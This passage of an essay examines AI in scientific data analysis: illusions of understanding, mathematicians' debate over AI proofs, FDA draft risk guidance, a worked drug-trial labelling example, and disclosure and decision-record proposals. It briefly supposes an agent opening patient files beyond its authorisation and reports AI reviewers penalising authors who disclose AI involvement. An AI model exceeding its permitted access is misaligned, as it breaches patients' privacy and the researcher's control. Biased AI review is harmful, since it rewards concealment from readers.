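Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, worry more about researchers' own judgement. They describe four roles that scientists hope AI will fill. An Oracle reads the literature and suggests hypotheses, a Surrogate produces data or stands in for human participants, an Arbiter judges other people's research, and a Quant analyses data. Scientists hope that a Quant will label texts and images that would take people too long to label, and find patterns that no human mind could grasp.

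AI tools for data analysis appeal to scientists because they seem faster and more objective than people. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people were more willing to trust AI with tasks that seemed objective, required careful thought or came with a heavy workload. Data analysis often fits all three descriptions.

Crockett and Messeri warn that a scientist who models something with a Quant may believe she understands it much better than she does, which psychologists call an illusion of explanatory depth. In an interview for Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, they discussed research on people who used search engines and mistook access to information for knowledge of their own. The hospital researcher could make the same mistake if she receives a fluent report on readmissions and has never looked at the records herself.

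Messeri and Crockett also think a whole field can overestimate what it knows. If AI makes some kinds of research much faster, scientists may drift toward questions it handles well and wrongly think they are exploring every worthwhile hypothesis. They may also assume that AI has no point of view, although it reflects its developers and training data. Messeri and Crockett compare the result to a monoculture in farming, which is efficient, but a single pest can destroy the entire crop. They do not expect better models to solve these problems, and think more convincing models could lead scientists to trust AI even more.

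Their article reports no experiment, and later evidence about agents only partly supports it. Gao and Xiao's agents relied on one method far more than human teams did, but Codex did not narrow the range of methods in the immigration study. Brodeur and colleagues' finding that teams with ChatGPT caught fewer major errors is consistent with an illusion of understanding but does not establish one.

Messeri and Crockett do not want to ban AI from science. In the interview, Crockett suggested that funders and journals support a range of approaches and protect money for research AI cannot do. The astrophysicist Héloïse Stevance gives more practical advice in *Computers can help us to do science, but they can’t understand it*. She needs automation because it would take her a year to compare the images one sky survey takes in a night. But she starts with the simplest tool that works, and tries a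 more complex one only after studying where the simple one fails. She also advises scientists to ask why a method works and then try to make it fail, which would have been a good way to find the mark on the X-rays.

### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Mathematics separates understanding from reliability more clearly, because a proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct even if no person understands it. In September 2026, Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* reported on a declaration signed by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The declaration appeared a week after AI had solved one of the subject's biggest open problems.

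In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and his fellow medallists (2026) accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving problems only a "tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sign that someone had found new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, and that mathematicians will stop passing ideas from one generation to the next. They also point out that teachers often choose problems to develop a student's abilities, so the answer may matter less than the work of finding it.

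In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) supports that last point with a story from his childhood. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the differences between successive cubes. He failed, but later understood sequences of differences much better because he had discovered them himself. Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. He did not sign the letter because some mathematicians, himself included, care most about solving problems and see understanding as a means to that end, and he does not think this attitude is wrong.

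In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they have not fully understood, and some proofs run to thousands of pages that no individual can take in. He therefore considers checked machine proofs an addition to the mathematician's tools. In the same post, the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but says that universities and journals had long rewarded output instead. As a remedy, Sanderson (2026) proposes in *If math is more than proof* that new and compelling explanations receive the kind of academic credit traditionally given to new proofs.

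Nguyen's argument is weaker for data analysis, which has no equivalent of a proof checker. A mathematician can build on a checked theorem she doesn't understand with little risk that it is false. An analyst often finds errors because she understands the data. Someone who spends a week cleaning the hospital's records by hand may ask a nurse about the strange codes and learn that 1 means an unanswered call. If an agent cleans them in ten minutes, that conversation won't happen unless someone arranges it.

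### How each side could be wrong

An experiment could show whether explanations make opaque models more reliable. Two teams would receive the same opaque predictor and budget. One would study how the predictor works, and the other would run more tests. The organisers would then change the equipment, the patients or the way staff keep records, and count how many of the resulting failures each team had predicted. If the first team did clearly better, people who think testing is enough would have to reconsider. It would be hard to insist on explanations for the sake of reliability if the testers did as well or better.

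Another experiment could test for illusions of understanding. Scientists would analyse a dataset either alone or with an agent, rate how well they understood the result, and predict how it would change if certain data changed. If those who used the agent overrated their understanding by more than those who worked alone, that would support Messeri and Crockett's claim about individual scientists. Testing their claim about whole fields would require a longer study of whether topics and methods become less varied as more scientists adopt AI.

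Sullivan's view would be hard to defend if scientists had equally strong evidence linking a transparent model and an opaque one to a phenomenon, but learned far more about the phenomenon from the transparent one. Zakharova's argument depends on what is inside AlphaFold. If researchers found only shortcuts there, AlphaFold would lack the hidden principle that the argument assumes. If they extracted a real principle of folding, people could learn it, so the principle would no longer be strongly opaque. Neither discovery would settle whether something that no human can ever grasp deserves to be called knowledge, which depends partly on how we choose to use the word.

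An experiment also can't show that understanding is the true goal of mathematics. But universities could compare students who struggle with problems on their own with students who read AI solutions, and see which group later produces better questions and ideas. If the students who read AI solutions did just as well, the medallists would have less reason to worry about training. Nguyen would have to explain the result if the students who worked on their own did clearly better.

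## Matching the checks to the stakes

Researchers who disagree about whether an unexplained result can be scientific knowledge often agree that an analysis needs stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. The principle is hard to apply because it doesn't settle whether a researcher should check 50 of a model's labels or 5,000, or what to do if the check goes badly. One detailed attempt to answer such questions is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about drugs. Journals have focused more on getting authors to disclose that they used AI.

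### The FDA's seven steps

The draft covers AI that produces information to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, from animal studies to manufacturing and monitoring side effects after the drug goes on sale. It excludes drug discovery. It also excludes office work, such as drafting a submission, that does not affect patients, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

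The agency published the draft for comment in January 2025 and has not finalised it. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, which mentions more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, still calls it a draft, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists it as pending. Even a final version would only make recommendations, because the agency's guidance is generally not legally binding. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency has since lost its chief AI officer and its commissioner, who had championed AI. The acting commissioner says AI remains a priority.

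A company first states the question the model will help answer. It then describes the "context of use", meaning exactly what the model will do and what other evidence the company will use alongside it. In one of the draft's two invented examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to decide which participants are at low risk and can go home. In the other, a model examines images of every vial of an injectable drug to check whether it holds the right volume, and staff also measure the volume in a sample from each batch.

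Next, the company rates the risk of using the model by combining two judgements. *Model influence* is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how serious a wrong decision would be, counting both how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. The model that sends participants home rates high on both, so its risk is high. A badly filled vial can lead to a medication error, so the consequence is also high in that case, but the staff's measurements reduce the model's influence to low, so the risk is medium.

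The same model can therefore be low-risk in one study and high-risk in another, and a company can lower the risk by adding independent evidence, without changing the model. The draft mentions only in a footnote that some risk-rating methods also consider how easily someone would detect the harm. Ease of detection deserves more weight in data analysis, because an unnoticed error may go uncorrected for years.

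The company then writes a plan for showing that the model is good enough for this use. For a high-risk model, the agency may want to know how the developers designed and trained it, what data they used, and how it performs on test data kept separate from the training data. Every performance figure should come with a confidence interval. If a person will review the model's output, the company should test the person and the model together, which is sensible because reviewers often miss errors. For some low-risk models, the agency may ask for very little information.

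The last three steps are to carry out the plan, report the results and any departures from the plan, and judge whether the model is adequate. If it is not, the company can add other evidence, test the model more rigorously, train it on more data, add controls to reduce the risk, change the type of model, or narrow or abandon the use.

The draft largely accepts that a tested black box can be good enough. It acknowledges that it may be hard to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, so it asks how the company developed the model. Its main ideas come from an engineering standard for physics-based simulations of medical devices, so it is closely related to the verification and validation that Durán and Formanek describe. It goes further than they do by adjusting the amount of evidence to how the model will be used.

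The framework fits a general language model less well. Under the draft, a company that starts from a model someone else trained should specify the training data. A company that uses a closed model cannot do this, and neither can most users of open-weight models. But the draft allows alternative approaches, so the company could try to persuade the agency to accept stronger test results instead.

### One labelling task at two levels of stakes

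Suppose a model flags texts that report a liver injury in someone taking a particular drug. A pharmacologist uses it to sort 20,000 abstracts so she can read the most promising ones first. A company wants to use the same model on the clinical notes of 2,000 trial participants, half of whom took the drug and half a placebo. The number of liver injuries is a safety endpoint of the trial, an outcome regulators will use to judge whether the drug is safe.

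The pharmacologist's reading probably falls outside the draft's scope, but she can still follow its steps. The ratings below are one reasonable judgement.

| Step | Sorting abstracts | Safety endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which abstracts should she read first? | Does the drug cause more liver injuries than the placebo? |
| Context of use | The model sets the order, and she reads an abstract before using it | The model alone decides who had a liver injury |
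| Model influence | Low | High |
| Decision consequence | Low: wasted reading or a missed idea | High: an unsafe drug may reach patients |
| Model risk | Low | High |
| Plan | Check about 100 random abstracts | Fix the model version and prompt, set acceptable error rates in advance, and have clinicians label notes without seeing the model's answers or who took the drug |
| Documentation | Model, prompt and date | Full report, including departures from the plan |
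| If the model is inadequate | Reword the prompt or read more abstracts | Add other evidence or stop using the model for this purpose |

Suppose the model finds 90 percent of the texts that report an injury and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. If 500 of the abstracts report an injury, the pharmacologist gets 450 of them at the top of her list, mixed with 195 irrelevant ones that she can discard as she reads. She may miss the other 50, but she can find some of them through the references in the papers she reads.

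Suppose 40 of the 1,000 participants on the drug and 20 of the 1,000 on the placebo had a liver injury in the trial. The model finds 36 and 18 of them, and wrongly flags about 10 people in each group, so the company would count 46 injuries on the drug and 28 on the placebo. The model classified 98.7 percent of the participants correctly, and its error rates are the same in both groups, but a drug that doubles the risk would seem to raise it by only about 64 percent.

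The company's best option is to rely less on the model by having clinicians read the notes of the roughly 73 participants it flagged and remove the false alarms. That would leave 36 and 18 cases, which is the correct ratio, although the count would still omit six injured people.

Checking a random sample of the other 1,927 participants is a poor way to find those six, because a sample of 300 has about a 36 percent chance of containing none of them. If the clinicians found no missed injuries in the sample, the 95 percent upper confidence limit would still be 18 missed injuries among all the unflagged participants. In the extreme case where all 18 had taken the placebo, both groups would have had 36 injuries and the apparent danger would disappear.

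Blood tests would be more useful, because they can show liver damage that nobody mentioned in the notes. Clinicians could review everyone with an abnormal result, whatever the model had answered. They could also read all 2,000 sets of notes, which would take one clinician about 170 hours at five minutes each. That is little work for a drug trial, so the company may have little reason to use the model. Reading everything would be unrealistic for 200,000 patient records collected after the drug goes on sale, and a statistical correction based on expert labels becomes much more attractive there.

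### What journals and research bodies ask for

Publishers' rules on AI deal mainly with disclosure and responsibility. *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality* (Leung, 2026) advises authors who submit to the medical publisher JMIR to name AI tools in the methods section, as they would any other research instrument, and adds that they remain responsible for the work. In *Stay traceable*, the publisher Frontiers recommends that researchers also log their prompts, model versions and dates. Under the European Commission's guidelines on generative AI in research, first issued in 2024, researchers are likewise responsible for their output and should state which tools they used substantially.

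Many researchers find such rules unclear. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) cites a survey in which 74 percent did not know when to disclose their use of AI. Oxford University Press responded by updating its guidelines in September 2026. PLOS then changed its policies too, and *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) explains the changes.

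The International Science Council (2026) published principles for a shared standard in connection with that year's World Conference on Research Integrity. Under these principles, researchers should disclose what they used AI for and how it may have affected the results, with more detail when AI replaced their own decisions than when it gave minor help. This distinction resembles the FDA's idea of model influence. But if disclosure depended on influence alone, a student whose agent chose a regression for a class project would have to make the same statement as a ministry whose agent chose one for a payment policy.

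Reporting checklists call for more detail. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 checklist for medical research with language models, has 19 main items and 50 sub-items, which apply or not depending on the type of study and the task. A completed checklist makes a study much easier to judge, but the study can still be poor. For example, a researcher can accurately report that she tested her model on 20 unrepresentative notes.

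The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) compares disclosing AI use to declaring funding and conflicts of interest. Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough* rejects a similar comparison, on the grounds that giving a task to AI is a choice of method, so researchers should have to explain why they trust a black box. This seems right for data analysis. A funding declaration alerts readers to possible bias, but readers who are told that a model labelled the notes still need to know its error rate.

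Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, argues against compulsory disclosure statements, although he requires them from his own students. He points out that editors and reviewers have to check the evidence in any case, and that a dishonest author can leave the disclosure box unchecked. He reports that the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* does not require disclosure but expects authors to describe in their methods any AI they used to conduct the research. Under that policy, a researcher who used a model to label patients would be expected to report it, but she would not have to disclose using one to polish her sentences.

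*Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency* found that more preprints now disclose AI use. It also found that a disclosure is not a reliable sign that the authors shared their code or data, even when they named the tool and described its purpose.

AI reviewers may also penalise authors who disclose how much of the work AI did. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that AI systems reviewing papers did not penalise authors for disclosing AI assistance. However, some penalised them for disclosing that an agent had run the experiments under the authors' review, and all penalised them for disclosing that AI had done all the work. A journal that uses such reviewers could reward authors for leaving out the facts that readers of a critical analysis most need.

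### A record of decisions

In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*, 3 December 2026), Trattner argues that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. AI systems now help researchers decide what to study, and readers can't learn about that influence from a statement in the finished paper. Trattner wants researchers to keep a short record as they work so that others can check those choices.

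Researchers rarely publish anything like this now. UC OSPO Network's *Who did the thinking* describes a review of 547 environmental science papers from 2024 to 2026 that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it suggested, or which suggestions the researchers accepted, changed or rejected. The network has an interest in finding this gap because it is promoting its own recording tool, but the finding agrees with what the hospital's five-line script showed about missing reasons.

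Several proposals describe what a record could contain. *Disclosure is not documentation* lists the task, the model, the type of input, the prompt or kind of prompt, what the researcher did with the output, and how a person verified it. It accepts a brief disclosure if AI only corrected spelling or grammar. *TRACE* (2026) presents software that keeps such records as plain files beside a project's code. When an agent revises an analysis, the record links the researcher's instructions to the new code, the resulting table, the checks, and the decision to accept the work. Work stays marked as unaccepted until someone accepts it, so researchers do not have to approve work they haven't looked at to keep up with the agent.

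For the hospital's study of phone calls, one entry might record that the researcher asked the agent to exclude unusual patients and that the agent tried limits of 14, 21, 30 and 60 days. The entry would include the estimate for each limit, the reason for choosing 30 and the name of the person who approved the choice. A reader could then see whether 30 days was the only limit that gave a significant result.

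If the form also has a field for who confirmed the meaning of each code, a reviewer can see when nobody did and has a chance of catching a mistake that everyone involved shared, such as the misreading of code 1. *TRACE* acknowledges that its software does not guarantee better research. A larger version of the DiscoveryAgent test, in which reviewers looked for planted errors, could show whether decision records help.

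### What 17 scientists want from agents

Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, describes interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists about what they would need in order to trust agents with their own studies. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, develops open language models and AI tools for science. Its researchers identified five dimensions of trust in the answers:

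- Validation: researchers can check the results and the methods behind them.
- Privacy: the agent protects sensitive information.
- Objectivity: researchers can recognise bias, such as a search that finds only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis.
- Accountability: someone is responsible for verifying the findings and standing behind them.
- Transparency: researchers can see how the agent reached an answer.

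A risk rating should cover privacy and accountability as well as accuracy, because an agent can do serious harm during the analysis even if its result is correct. For example, it could calculate the hospital's readmission rates perfectly but open patient files that the researcher had not authorised it to read. This risk hardly exists for the pharmacologist, because her abstracts are public.

Ai2 proposes tests based on these concerns. One would check whether an agent overlooks contradictory studies in a literature review, and another whether a coding agent opens files outside its permitted scope. Ai2 also hopes to build a benchmark, with scientists helping to choose its practices and safety requirements.

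Seventeen interviews can show that a concern exists but not how common it is. Even in a random sample of 17, a concern that one scientist in ten holds would have a 17 percent chance of never coming up. This sample was not random, because Ai2 recruited from a network of researchers it had built through earlier surveys. The interviewees also disagreed about the future, with some excited about faster progress and others worried about whether human scientists would still have a role.

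### The burden on small teams

*Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* points out that even modest use of a language model over a typical writing project can produce dozens of conversations and hundreds of prompts. A researcher who has to disclose them may need many hours to find them, remove private material and arrange the rest so that someone else can follow it. If every disclosure takes that long, some otherwise honest researchers will probably disclose nothing.

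This is a good argument against demanding every prompt from everyone, but a weaker one against keeping records of critical analyses. An agent's software can save its code and prompts automatically, so the researcher mainly has to explain the choices that affect the result. She should do this as she works, because Research Information's *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?* warns that researchers may not be able to reconstruct afterwards exactly how they used AI.

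Testing is more expensive than recording. A drug company can pay clinicians to label thousands of notes, while two sociologists with no grant cannot. If two people each label 500 texts at three minutes a text, they need 50 hours in total. Lower standards for small teams would be hard to justify, since a wrong payment rule harms patients just as much when a small team produced the evidence. A small team can instead rely less on the model, for example by using it to find relevant speeches and then coding a random sample by hand. Funders could also pay for shared sets of expert labels, as long as they keep the labels private so that models are not trained on them.

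### Forms in place of evidence

A rule can also produce paperwork without making results more reliable. University of Turku's *"We used AI for editing" is not enough* proposes that researchers state how AI affects the validity of their findings, rather than whether they used it. Medical researchers already have to discuss the weaknesses of their samples and measuring instruments, and a language model that makes systematic errors threatens a study's validity in the same way.

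A useful statement for the liver study would be that the model missed 10 percent of injuries and wrongly flagged 1 percent of uninjured participants, that clinicians reviewed all flagged cases, and that up to 18 injuries might remain among the unflagged participants. An editor can use those numbers to judge whether the checks were good enough, which she can't do if the paper says only "The authors used a language model and take full responsibility for the content."

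The FDA's draft framework does better here than most disclosure rules, because it calls for test results and allows the agency to find them inadequate. But its risk ratings depend on expert judgement, and a company has a financial interest in a low rating. The draft encourages companies to discuss the rating with the agency early. An academic usually rates her own study alone, and may call it exploratory to avoid the extra work. A funder or journal could reduce this temptation by agreeing on the rating with her before she has any results.

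### When the stakes change later

Researchers often cannot know how others will use their work. Suppose the pharmacologist's labels serve her well for choosing what to read, and she then publishes the sorted abstracts as a dataset. Two years later, another group uses the same labels to estimate how many studies report liver injuries from the drug. They count 645 when the true number is 500, an overestimate of 29 percent, and a health agency cites their figure in a warning to doctors.

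Under the FDA's approach, evidence that a model is credible applies only to a particular use, so a company that wants to use the model for something else has to assess it again. Nobody enforces a rule like this when academics reuse one another's data. But testing every dataset as if lives depended on it would waste a lot of work, because most exploratory labels never support an important decision.

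The pharmacologist can instead make later checks easier. If she used an open model, she can save a copy. She can also publish the prompt, the model version and the results of her 100 spot checks, and state that she tested the labels only for choosing what to read. The second group would then know they needed a larger expert sample before counting anything, and could draw it from the same 20,000 abstracts.
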